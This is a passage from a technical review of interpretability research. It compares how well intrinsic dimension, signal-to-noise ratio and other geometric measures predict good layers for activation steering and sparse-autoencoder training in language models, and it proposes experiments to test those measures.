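- **Manifold capacity** measures how easily a flat boundary separates the two groups after projection onto a few random dimensions.
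- **Intrinsic dimension** is the TwoNN estimate for the cloud of differences between the positive and negative texts.

The signal-to-noise ratio is

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}$$

where $\Sigma^+$ and $\Sigma^-$ are the covariance matrices of the positive and negative activations, and each trace adds up the variance over all dimensions.

Some datasets are easier to steer than others at every layer, so a simple correlation would mix differences between datasets with differences between layers. Bhattarai and Alhanai therefore removed the average effect of each dataset, and in a separate analysis the average effect of each layer. These correlations with steerability remained:

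| Property | Pearson, dataset effects removed | Pearson, layer effects removed | Spearman, dataset effects removed | Spearman, layer effects removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Mean alignment | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.20 | −0.05 |

Choosing a layer means comparing layers on the same dataset, so the most relevant correlations are those with dataset effects removed. With these effects removed, intrinsic dimension has a weak positive correlation with steerability. The Pearson correlation is 0.33, which accounts for about 11% of the variation, compared with 55% for the signal-to-noise ratio. The correlation is positive in all six models, ranging from 0.20 to 0.42.

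Even this weak relationship may come from depth alone. If dimension and steerability both tend to be higher in the same part of the network, they will correlate even if dimension adds no information beyond the layer's position. The analysis didn't remove dataset and layer effects together, which would have helped to show whether it does. When Bhattarai and Alhanai removed layer effects alone, the correlation fell almost to zero, so dimension is also a poor guide to which datasets are easier to steer at a given layer.

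The direction of the relationship between intrinsic dimension and steerability also varies between groups of datasets. Across the personality datasets, a higher dimension went with slightly lower steerability in all six models, with Pearson correlations from −0.07 to −0.29. Across the safety datasets, the correlations were positive, between 0.40 and 0.62. These figures mix datasets and layers, but they make it hard to recommend a high or low dimension in general.

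Signal-to-noise ratio probably works better because it measures how accurately the examples reveal the wanted direction. Suppose the true averages differ only along that direction and the errors in the examples are independent. If $R$ is the true signal-to-noise ratio, the squared cosine between the estimated vector and the true direction is roughly

$$\frac{nR}{1+nR}$$

With 400 pairs, a ratio of 0.01 gives a cosine of about 0.89. A ratio of 0.001 gives a cosine of about 0.53, which means most of the added vector's squared length is noise.

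Bhattarai and Alhanai tested this explanation on artificial data where they knew the true direction. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the vector and the true direction. Intrinsic dimension had a correlation of −0.42 with this cosine when they pooled all the data, but the typical correlation was close to zero among datasets built in the same way. Intrinsic dimension mainly reflected how they had built the data rather than how well the vector matched the true direction.

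Steerability has its own bias because it depends on the vector's length. Doubling the length roughly doubles the slope at small strengths, even though a researcher could get the same steering effect by keeping the original vector and doubling $\alpha$. The signal-to-noise ratio also contains the vector's squared length, which may partly explain why it is related to steerability. Length can't fully explain the relationship, because in the Llama models squared length alone had almost no Pearson correlation with steerability on the personality datasets.

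### What remains untested about the ordinary-text peak

This study measures the intrinsic dimension of the differences between paired texts' activations. The profiles in earlier sections, which Baroni and colleagues measured on ordinary text, reflect variation in topic, grammar and wording. Subtraction removes much of that variation, so the dimension of the differences mainly reflects how the effect of changing the answer varies from question to question. The two profiles could peak at different layers, and a weak result for one doesn't show that the other would fail.

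Existing results for Llama models with 8 billion parameters don't show whether choosing a layer from the dimension peak works better than using the middle layer. The best layer for analogies was 15 in the base model and 11 in the instruction-tuned one, while Bhattarai and Alhanai found the highest average steerability at layer 13. All three layers are inside the broad dimension peak, but the middle layer is inside it too.

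A direct test would use an instruction-tuned model whose intrinsic dimension peaks far from the middle layer. Many of the models with such peaks, including OPT-1.3B and Pythia-6.9B, are base models, and some behaviours may be impossible to steer in them at any layer. The researcher would measure the profile on ordinary text, choose a steering strength for each layer on validation prompts, and compare steering at the peak, the middle layer and the best layer on new prompts. The behaviours should include single-token facts and traits such as refusal, since their best layers may differ.

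### Selectors built from the contrast examples

Two more specialised selectors reuse the activations from which researchers compute the steering vector. Sun, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LayerNavigator*, score each layer by adding two terms:

$$S_\ell = D_\ell + C_\ell$$

The separation term $D_\ell$ is the share of the variation along the steering vector that comes from the difference between the positive and negative groups. The consistency term $C_\ell$ is the average cosine between the steering vector and each pair's difference. A layer scores highly if the groups are far apart and the pairs' differences point in similar directions. *Predictable Steering* (Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues) also uses a measure of separation along the steering vector, and reports that this measure reliably identifies the best steering layer.

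Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TOPOSTEER*, score the spread of the differences instead. TopoSteer treats each pair's difference as a point and connects the points with a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of straight lines that joins them all. It chooses the layer with the longest tree. In the standard version, both the directions and the lengths of the differences affect the tree. A second version first rescales every difference to length one, so only the directions matter.

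The two methods can disagree. For example, suppose we have four pairs in two dimensions, and all four negative texts are at the origin. The differences at layer A are (4, 1), (4, −1), (5, 0) and (3, 0). At layer B they are (4, 3), (4, −3), (7, 0) and (1, 0). Both layers have the same steering vector, (4, 0), but the differences at layer B are three times as far from it.

| Score | Layer A | Layer B |
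|---|---|---|
| Separation | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| Consistency | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| LayerNavigator total | 1.93 | 1.54 |
| TopoSteer tree length, standard | 4.2 | 12.7 |
| TopoSteer tree length, unit-length | 0.5 | 1.3 |

LayerNavigator selects layer A, and both versions of TopoSteer select layer B. The real TopoSteer method first rescales every coordinate to have the same overall variation, which brings the two standard tree lengths closer together, at 5.1 and 7.0, but doesn't change either version's choice.

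Nguyen and colleagues prove that this reversal occurs whenever the averages and the rescaling stay fixed while individual examples become more spread out. The tree gets longer and the separation term falls. The proof doesn't show that the layer with more spread is better for steering. Bhattarai and Alhanai found that layers with less variation relative to the mean difference were more steerable, which seems to suggest the opposite. The studies use different measures of success, so they don't directly contradict each other, but TopoSteer still needs an explanation for why greater spread should help.

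One argument for TopoSteer is that its layer ranking is less sensitive to the format of the questions than LayerNavigator's scores are, although a stable ranking can still be wrong. In these datasets, "yes" is the wanted answer to half the questions and "no" to the other half, so the difference between the two words enters the pairs with opposite signs. It cancels in the average and doesn't affect the steering vector, but it splits the pair differences into two clusters. In one example, removing the yes/no direction changed LayerNavigator's separation scores but left TopoSteer's top five layers unchanged.

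Neither method uses intrinsic dimension. Tree length is related to it, because points that vary in more independent directions tend to be farther from their nearest neighbours. But tree length also grows with the size of the cloud, so a long tree doesn't necessarily mean a high dimension.

### TopoSteer's results beside random choice

Nguyen and colleagues tested their selectors on six personality traits in five instruction-tuned models. They used about 700 pairs to compute each vector and 100 further examples to test it. The score is the average probability that the model gives to the answer matching the trait. These are the results for steering at one layer, in per cent:

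| Model | No steering | Random layer | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer, standard | TopoSteer, unit-length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 66.7 | 70.5 | 73.8 | 72.8 | 72.8 |
| Llama-8B | 77.6 | 80.0 | 81.3 | 83.4 | 82.7 |
| Qwen-3B | 64.3 | 63.9 | 64.3 | 64.9 | 71.8 |
| Qwen-7B | 85.2 | 85.6 | 85.6 | 85.8 | 85.7 |
| Qwen-32B | 82.7 | 83.1 | 83.4 | 83.2 | 83.2 |
| Average | 75.3 | 76.6 | 77.7 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

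The unit-length version has the best average, but its lead comes from Qwen-3B. Without that model, LayerNavigator averages 81.0% and the two versions of TopoSteer average 81.3% and 81.1%. A random layer averages 79.8%. In Qwen-7B and Qwen-32B, a random layer is within half a percentage point of the best selector, so those models provide little evidence about which rule is better.

Nguyen and colleagues also steered at two and three layers at once, which gives 15 comparisons in total. They report that TopoSteer beat LayerNavigator in ten, tied in one and lost in four, but that count matches only the unit-length version. The standard version won seven, tied one and lost seven, so the evidence doesn't establish that it is better than LayerNavigator. Against randomly chosen layers, the standard version won 12 of the 15 comparisons, and the unit-length version and LayerNavigator each won 13.

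When steering one layer, choosing by separation alone averaged 76.5%, slightly worse than choosing at random. This is more evidence that a readable layer isn't always a good place to steer. The main results don't include the simplest rule, a fixed middle layer, so we can't tell from them whether any of these selectors improves on it.

The largest differences are in Qwen-3B. For conscientiousness with three layers, LayerNavigator selected layers 21 to 23 and reached 51.58%, while unit-length TopoSteer selected layers 33 to 35 and reached 84.86%. This is one trait in one model, but it shows that two selectors given the same examples can choose very different depths and get very different results.

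The test may favour late layers because it scores only the next answer token. A vector added near the output can change the probabilities of "yes" and "no" quite directly. If the model gives one of them too much probability across all the questions, correcting that bias could raise the score without making the model more conscientious in longer responses. Scoring open-ended text after steering at both sets of layers would help show whether the advantage of late layers extends beyond the answer token.

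When steering at several layers, adding a vector at layer 10 changes the activations at layer 20, so they are no longer the ones that the selector scored. Nguyen and colleagues therefore tried adding one vector at a time and recomputing the scores after each addition, but this didn't help consistently. With three layers in Llama-3B, recomputing lowered the standard version from 80.5% to 78.1% and the unit-length version from 77.4% to 73.1%.

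### Selecting a layer for a language or an input

Changing a model's output language may require a different balance. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) proposes steering where languages share some structure but are still distinct. At each layer, the method computes one vector per language and measures the correlations between the vectors. If $\lambda_1$ is the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix and the sum runs over all its eigenvalues, the shared structure and the separation are

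$$f_\ell = \frac{\lambda_1}{\sum_j \lambda_j}, \qquad s_\ell = 1 - f_\ell$$

The rule selects a layer where the two are equal, so $f_\ell$ is one half. If every pair of the study's 21 language vectors had the same correlation, that correlation would be about 0.48 at the selected layer, compared with 0.25 if there were only three languages. Adding or removing languages may therefore change the selected layer even when the model stays the same.

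The study applies the rule to Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, steering through sparse autoencoders trained on several languages. It reports that layers chosen this way give a steadier balance between producing the right language and keeping the text accurate. Layer 23 of 42, one of the layers it examines in Gemma, is close to the middle, so a fixed middle layer would again be an important comparison.

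Other methods choose the layer separately for each prompt. *Where to Steer* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) trains a predictor to do this, using the results of steering at candidate layers. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (Nelwan and Wicaksono, 2026) extends the approach to several layers and also chooses how many to use. Vogels and colleagues keep the set of layers fixed and vary the steering strength instead. At each token, they usually steer as strongly as they can while keeping the activation within the normal range for the desired behaviour.

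Nguyen and colleagues compared standard TopoSteer with Nelwan and Wicaksono's method, which adapts to each prompt. Averaged over the five models and one to three layers, TopoSteer reached 78.9% and the adaptive method reached 81.3%, though the adaptive method produced slightly less fluent text. The comparison leaves out the unit-length version of TopoSteer, which averages 81.5% on the same tasks, about the same as the adaptive method.

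The adaptive method averaged 15.9 minutes per model for all six traits, including the time to test candidate layers, compared with 8.4 minutes for TopoSteer. Avoiding those tests saved less than eight minutes per model because each test only needed the probability of a one-token answer. For tasks like these, it is practical to test the candidate layers directly. Skipping the tests would save more time if each one required the model to write a long response and a person or program to judge it.

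## Choosing layers for sparse autoencoders

Because a sparse autoencoder needs a separate training run for each layer, researchers often choose the layer by judgement. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, steered Gemma-2-9B with autoencoders at two of its 42 layers. They chose layer 32 because they expected steering to work reasonably well in the second half of the model, and layer 17 arbitrarily, to check whether their method also worked earlier. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026), a study of spatial reasoning, chooses layers more systematically, training each autoencoder at the layer where a probe did best on the same group of tasks.

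No published study appears to have chosen autoencoder layers from an intrinsic dimension profile and compared them with other layers on practical tasks. The closest evidence covers only reconstruction and suggests that layers with a high intrinsic dimension are harder to reconstruct. *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (2025) also combines intrinsic dimension with sparse autoencoders, but it uses the autoencoders to find which properties of a text are associated with a high dimension.

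### How researchers score an autoencoder

Researchers call each direction in an autoencoder's dictionary, together with its coefficient, a latent. A latent is active on a token if its coefficient for that token isn't zero. The average number of active latents per token, written $L_0$, measures sparsity. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) recommend comparing autoencoders at several values of $L_0$ between 20 and 200, because many other scores change with $L_0$.

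The usual measure of reconstruction is explained variance. If $\hat h$ is the reconstruction of an activation $h$, and $\bar h$ is the average activation at that layer, it is

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

Some researchers instead divide the squared error by the squared length of $h$. This normalised error can rank layers in the opposite order from explained variance. Suppose the average activation at layer A has a squared length of 90, the activations vary around it with a variance of 10, and the squared error is 2. The normalised error is about 2% and the explained variance is 80%. At layer B, the average has a squared length of 10, the variance is 90 and the squared error is 9. Layer B is worse on normalised error, at about 9%, but better on explained variance, at 90%.

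A small reconstruction error can still harm the model's predictions if it lies in a direction that later layers depend on. To measure this, researchers replace the real activation with the reconstruction and see how much the model's next-token loss rises. A rise of 0.4 means the geometric mean of the probability given to the correct next token falls by about a third.

Karvonen and colleagues rescale this rise into a score called loss recovered. If $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the original loss, $H^*$ is the loss with the reconstruction and $H_0$ is the loss when zeros replace the activation, the score is

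$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

This score is hard to compare across layers because $H_0$, the loss with zeros substituted, depends on the layer. If the loss rises from 2.5 to 2.9 after substitution, the score is 95% when zeros raise the loss to 10.5, but 90% when they raise it to 6.5. The unscaled rise, 0.4 in both cases, gives a fairer comparison.

Interpretability scores measure how well a short description of a latent predicts when it is active. A language model reads some texts that activate the latent and writes a description. A language model then uses the description to guess which texts in a new set activate the latent, and the score is the accuracy of these guesses.

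Other tests are closer to practical use. Sparse probing measures how well a concept can be detected from only the one or few latents most closely related to it. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact without altering others, for example making the model place Paris in Japan while still predicting that Parisians speak French. Karvonen and colleagues scored more than 200 autoencoders and found that better reconstruction at a given sparsity did not reliably improve practical results. The Matryoshka design reconstructed activations slightly worse than its competitors but separated concepts much better.

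### What intrinsic dimension could predict

Layers at the intrinsic dimension peak may hold richer content, which is a reason to train sparse autoencoders there. Cheng and colleagues found that probes for grammar and meaning usually reached their best accuracy within the peak, so an autoencoder trained there might find latents for more abstract properties. But activations that vary in more directions may also be harder to reconstruct from a fixed number of active latents.

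Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, analyse this problem in a simplified setting. Each activation has a stable part in one direction, such as that produced by a recurring word, and a variable part spread evenly over $m$ other directions. The dictionary contains all of these directions, so only the sparsity penalty can cause any loss. The penalty sets every coefficient below a threshold to zero and shrinks the others.

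If the total size of the variable part stays the same while $m$ grows, each coefficient gets smaller and more of them fall below the threshold. For example, if the penalty $\lambda$ is half the typical length of the variable part, the code keeps about 15% of that part's squared length when $m$ is 16, but only about 1% when $m$ is 64. The stable part is much easier to keep, so an autoencoder at a high-dimensional layer could recover recurring words and lose the variation that made the layer attractive. The calculation shows only that this could happen, because real training can respond by learning different directions.

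The profile is also often measured on different tokens from those used to train the autoencoder. Cheng and colleagues measured the last token of each snippet, while an autoencoder normally trains on every token, including those near the start of a text, which have little context. The intrinsic dimension could peak at a different layer when all tokens are included. To choose a layer for an autoencoder, it is better to measure the profile on tokens sampled from its training texts, preferably only one from each text.

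### Why dimension doesn't give the dictionary size

Suppose an autoencoder has 16,000 latents and 50 are active on a given token. As long as the same 50 stay active, the reconstruction can change only through their coefficients, so its local dimension is at most 50. The same limit would apply if the autoencoder had a million latents. Intrinsic dimension is therefore more closely related to the number of active latents than to the total number.

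Even this relationship is loose. A latent for "written in French" might have the same coefficient on every nearby French text, and so add one to $L_0$ but nothing to the local dimension. Several coefficients might also rise and fall together, and so add only one dimension in total.

A sparse autoencoder can use several latents for one curved feature, and the number depends on how many can be active at once. Suppose a model represents the time of day as a position on a circle around the origin. The circle has an intrinsic dimension of one. If two latents can be active at once, three evenly spaced directions can reproduce every point on it exactly. If only one can be active, eight evenly spaced directions leave an average squared error of 5%, and 32 directions leave 0.3%. The same one-dimensional feature could therefore use 3, 8 or 32 latents.

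The dictionary's directions also have an intrinsic dimension. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimated it for the first layer of GPT-2 Small at about 60 for latents that respond to a single word and about 118 for the others. These are estimates of how the dictionary's directions are arranged, so they shouldn't appear on the same curve as a profile of activations.

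### Dimension and reconstruction in Gemma 2

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *The Geometric Wall*. They measured the reconstruction error of 844 published autoencoders covering every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. They also estimated the geometry of each layer from 50,000 activations, drawn from about 5,000 texts. This sample is closer to an autoencoder's training data than last-token activations are, and its intrinsic dimension still peaked in the middle layers.

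The normalised reconstruction error rose through the early layers, also peaked in the middle layers, then fell somewhat before rising sharply at the very end. The same pattern appeared on a second collection of text and at every level of sparsity. These results are a reason not to choose the layer with the highest dimension if the goal is accurate reconstruction with few active latents.

Zaher and colleagues mainly analysed how much a larger dictionary helps. At a fixed sparsity, they modelled the error $E$ with a dictionary of $n$ latents as

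$$E \approx A\,n^{-\alpha}$$

where a higher $\alpha$ means that the error falls faster as the dictionary grows. At three layers of the smaller model, $\alpha$ ranged from 0.23 down to 0.12. Making the dictionary four times larger would therefore cut the error by about 27% at one of these layers and 15% at another.

Layers with a higher intrinsic dimension generally had a lower $\alpha$. In the larger model, dimension alone accounted for 81% of the variation in $\alpha$ between layers. Curvature, which measures how far the cloud of activations bends away from a flat surface, accounted for 93%. Using both together raised this only to 93.5%, because the two measures largely rise and fall together.

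Zaher and colleagues also tested whether geometry predicts $\alpha$ better than depth does, a comparison that most work on dimension profiles lacks. They held out blocks of neighbouring layers, left out the layers next to each block, and predicted $\alpha$ for the held-out layers. Dimension alone did better than every curve based only on depth, and so did each of the other three geometric measures. A dimension profile therefore contains some information about autoencoder training that a layer's position doesn't.

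They also trained autoencoders on 150 artificial surfaces where they could vary dimension and curvature independently, because the two are hard to separate in real models. Among surfaces with at least seven dimensions, dimension explained 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell, and curvature explained 9%. For the error that remained with the largest dictionary, curvature explained 51% and dimension 23%. The autoencoders reconstructed completely flat surfaces almost perfectly.

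Curvature may leave an error because a curved patch can extend into more directions than the active latents can cover. A flat patch with $d$ dimensions needs about $d$ active latents, but a curved patch can bend into as many as $d(d+1)/2$ further directions. At the six Gemma layers with the widest choice of dictionary sizes, the intrinsic dimension was about 15 to 26. Covering every possible direction there would take 135 to 377 active latents, but the main analysis used 50. At such layers, allowing more active latents may help more than enlarging the dictionary.

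One weakness of the width results is that the training budget varied with dictionary size, and the largest dictionaries may not have finished learning. In the first two layers of the larger model, the dictionary with 128,000 latents had a higher error than the one with 16,000. Some of the variation in $\alpha$ may therefore come from training. More importantly for choosing a layer, Zaher and colleagues didn't test interpretability, probing or editing, so a layer that is hard to reconstruct could still give the most useful latents.

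### Layer-by-layer results in other models

In Qwen3 models, which layers are hardest to reconstruct depends on the measure. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders at all 28 layers of Qwen3-1.7B. The autoencoders explained a substantial share of the variance in the residual stream at every layer, but how much their reconstructions raised the model's loss varied by layer. The reconstructions preserved most of the model's performance in the first two layers, did much worse in the third to fifth, and then improved gradually towards the output.

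The worst layers for loss are at a relative depth of about 0.11 to 0.18. Osman et al. found that dimension peaks in the central layers of the related Qwen3-8B. If the smaller model has a similar profile, its worst layers come before the peak, so high dimension is unlikely to be the main reason for the damage. He et al. suggest that the model mixes features more strongly in these early layers, but they didn't test this or measure dimension.

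They also found that doubling the target number of active latents from 80 to 160 hardly changed the explained variance but clearly reduced the rise in loss. Someone who chose a layer by explained variance alone would miss this difference.

The results for MLP outputs in Qwen3-4B fit the dimension hypothesis better, because explained variance was notably lower in the intermediate layers. Joshi and colleagues found that the central hump in dimension was clearest in MLP outputs, so high dimension could be making the intermediate layers' outputs harder to reconstruct. But the two studies used different models and texts, and nobody seems to have measured both dimension and explained variance on the same MLP outputs.

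Middle layers seem to have latents that depend less on particular words. Ma and colleagues examined autoencoders at every layer of Gemma-3-4B-Instruct, using worked solutions to hard mathematics problems. For each latent, they calculated the share of its total activation that came from the 30 tokens that activated it most. This share was lower in the middle layers than near either end, and activation there was spread more evenly across tokens.

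This is a reason to look for abstract latents in the middle of the network, but it doesn't show that the autoencoder has found them. Ma and colleagues took the 100 latents at a layer that best distinguished reasoning from other text, then inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activated each latent into unrelated text. These tokens activated between 45% and 90% of the latents, depending on the model, layer and dataset. They used another language model to examine 248 of the remaining latents, and it found counterexamples for all of them, such as text that contained no reasoning but still activated the latent.

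The number of latents that ignored the inserted tokens could change quickly with depth. In Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, it was 21 out of 100 at layer 17, 55 at layer 22 and 25 at layer 27 on the mathematics problems. In the 4-billion-parameter model, it was 10 or 11 at all three layers. If a rule for choosing layers is off by five, the error could matter a lot in the larger model but hardly at all in the smaller one.

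Early layers are better for studying individual words. Cho and colleagues found that 91% of the single-word latents in GPT-2 Small were in its first layer, while in Gemma models they were spread over about the first five. They then removed such latents from several larger models. In two Gemma models, removing them lowered the model's score for the word most when done in late layers. Removing them from early layers disrupted many later layers and caused 4 to 16 times as much total disruption as removing them from late layers. Early layers are therefore better for tracing how word information spreads, while late layers are better for changing the next word directly.

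### Good scores from random dictionaries

An autoencoder may score well on the standard measures without having found the model's features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space. When some directions were much more common than others, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance. Three types recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones, while the fourth recovered 43%.

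They then trained autoencoders on real activations, with some of the autoencoders' parameters fixed at or kept near random values. In one control, the dictionary's directions stayed fixed at random values. In another, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. This second dictionary scored an average of 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a normally trained one.

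The second control leaves considerable room for learning, although Korznikov and colleagues describe it as close to random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of up to 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that starting point. The fully frozen dictionary is therefore the cleaner control. It explained much less variance but did nearly as well on sparse probing.

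Their results also allow a rare comparison of two layers with equal training. They trained the same type of autoencoder at layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, with the same dictionary size, 160 active latents and 500 million tokens:

| Layer | Dictionary directions | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
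| 12 | Kept near random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 12 | Random and frozen | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| 19 | Fully trained | 0.887 | 0.806 | 0.512 |
| 19 | Kept near random start | 0.812 | 0.758 | 0.509 |
| 19 | Random and frozen | 0.404 | 0.709 | 0.492 |

Layer 12 is near the middle of the network, where Zaher and colleagues found the highest dimension. With full training, layer 19 was easier to reconstruct and better for probing, but layer 12 was much better for causal editing. A rule based on reconstruction would therefore pick the worse layer for editing. The editing score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing can score about 0.5, which is close to the scores at layer 19.

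Even the frozen dictionaries of random directions did better at probing in layer 19 and at editing in layer 12, so at least part of the difference between the layers comes from the activations themselves. Researchers can find where an autoencoder learns the most useful features by subtracting a random dictionary's score from the autoencoder's score at each layer.

The standard measures are still somewhat informative. Across two types of autoencoder and three layers from two models, fully trained autoencoders had significantly higher explained variance than frozen versions in all 30 comparisons. They were also significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. But their advantage is often small compared with the difference between layers.

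Very high explained variance can also come from a small training set. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* reports values above 0.996 for autoencoders in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each has 114,688 latents and was trained on about 300,000 to 420,000 tokens, roughly three per latent. An autoencoder that large could memorise much of such a narrow sample, so the score is weak evidence about whether the probe's best layer was the right place to train.

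### Autoencoders for every layer

For many open models, researchers no longer need to choose a layer before training, because someone has already trained an autoencoder at every layer. He and colleagues compare the main public collections:

| Collection | Models | Parts of each layer | Sparsity rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 | Residual stream, attention, MLP | JumpReLU |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 | Residual stream, attention, MLP | JumpReLU |
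| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | Residual stream, attention, MLP | TopK |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | Residual stream | TopK |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and 4B | Residual stream, attention, MLP | JumpReLU |

TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest coefficients for each token. JumpReLU keeps every coefficient above a learned threshold, so it can use more latents on some tokens than on others. The Qwen3-Instruct collection also covers the first nine layers of Qwen3-8B, but only for the residual stream.

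With one of these collections, a researcher can sweep the layers by evaluating existing autoencoders, without training any. Karvonen and colleagues designed their benchmark to take no more than one or two hours per autoencoder, so testing one at each of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers would take one or two days. This takes longer than estimating a dimension profile, but the results are directly relevant to the researcher's task.

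Results from different collections of autoencoders are hard to combine into one comparison of layers. Cho and colleagues removed single-word latents and checked whether each latent's word kept roughly the same rank in a logit-lens reading of the same layer. The rank held for 96 to 98% of latents in Llama Scope, compared with 62 to 71% in Gemma Scope's autoencoders for Gemma 2. Differences between the underlying models could explain part of this gap, but Cho and colleagues also found differences between two types of autoencoder trained on the same Gemma models. Comparisons between layers should therefore stay within one collection and use the same dictionary size and similar sparsity.

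Another way to avoid choosing a layer is to train one autoencoder on all of them. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2025) trained one autoencoder per model on the residual stream from every layer, treating each layer's activation as a separate example. With 32 active latents, the autoencoders left 8 to 11% of the variance unexplained in five Pythia models, which was comparable to autoencoders trained on single layers. The method did worse in Gemma 2 2B, where 21% of the variance remained unexplained and the model's loss rose by 1.48.

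Training one of these takes about as much computation as training a separate autoencoder for every layer on the same number of tokens. However, a single dictionary takes less storage and removes the need to match latents between layers afterwards.

Lawson and colleagues expected a latent to switch on at one layer and stay active through the later ones, since the residual stream carries information forward. Instead, a latent was often active at only one layer for a given token, but at different layers for different tokens. The variance in the active layer was about a hundred times greater across many tokens than for a single token. If the model's own features behave this way, a feature may have no single best layer, and choosing any one layer would miss some of its occurrences.

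### A test of layers chosen by dimension

A direct test would be to train sparse autoencoders at four layers of the same model: the onset of the dimension peak, the peak, the first valley after it, and the middle layer. These layers need to be far enough apart to give different results. OPT-1.3B is a reasonable candidate because its last-token profile has a stable peak three layers after the middle layer. The researcher should measure the profile again on a sample of the autoencoders' training tokens and choose the four layers before training.

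Every autoencoder should have the same design, dictionary size and number of training tokens. Testing only one value of $L_0$ could favour layers with a low dimension, so the comparison should cover several. Comparing four layers at three levels of sparsity with three random seeds would take 36 training runs. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one A100 graphics processor for each run on Gemma-2-2B or Llama-3-8B. At that rate, 36 runs would take about 18 days on one A100. Also training a version of each autoencoder with a frozen random dictionary would roughly double the time.

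The main scores should come from practical tasks such as sparse probing and causal editing, with reconstruction and interpretability reported separately. An ordinary linear probe at each layer would also help. If the probe improves from one layer to another by as much as the best latent does, the second layer is probably just easier to read, and the autoencoder may not be decomposing that layer any better.

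The existing Gemma collections allow a first test without training new autoencoders. A researcher could score the autoencoders at every layer on each task, find the best layer, and calculate the regret of choosing the peak and of choosing the middle. In Gemma 2 the dimension peaks near the middle, so the two may be almost the same layer. The onset and the valley would then be more informative comparisons, and distinguishing the peak from the middle would still require training new autoencoders in a model like OPT-1.3B.
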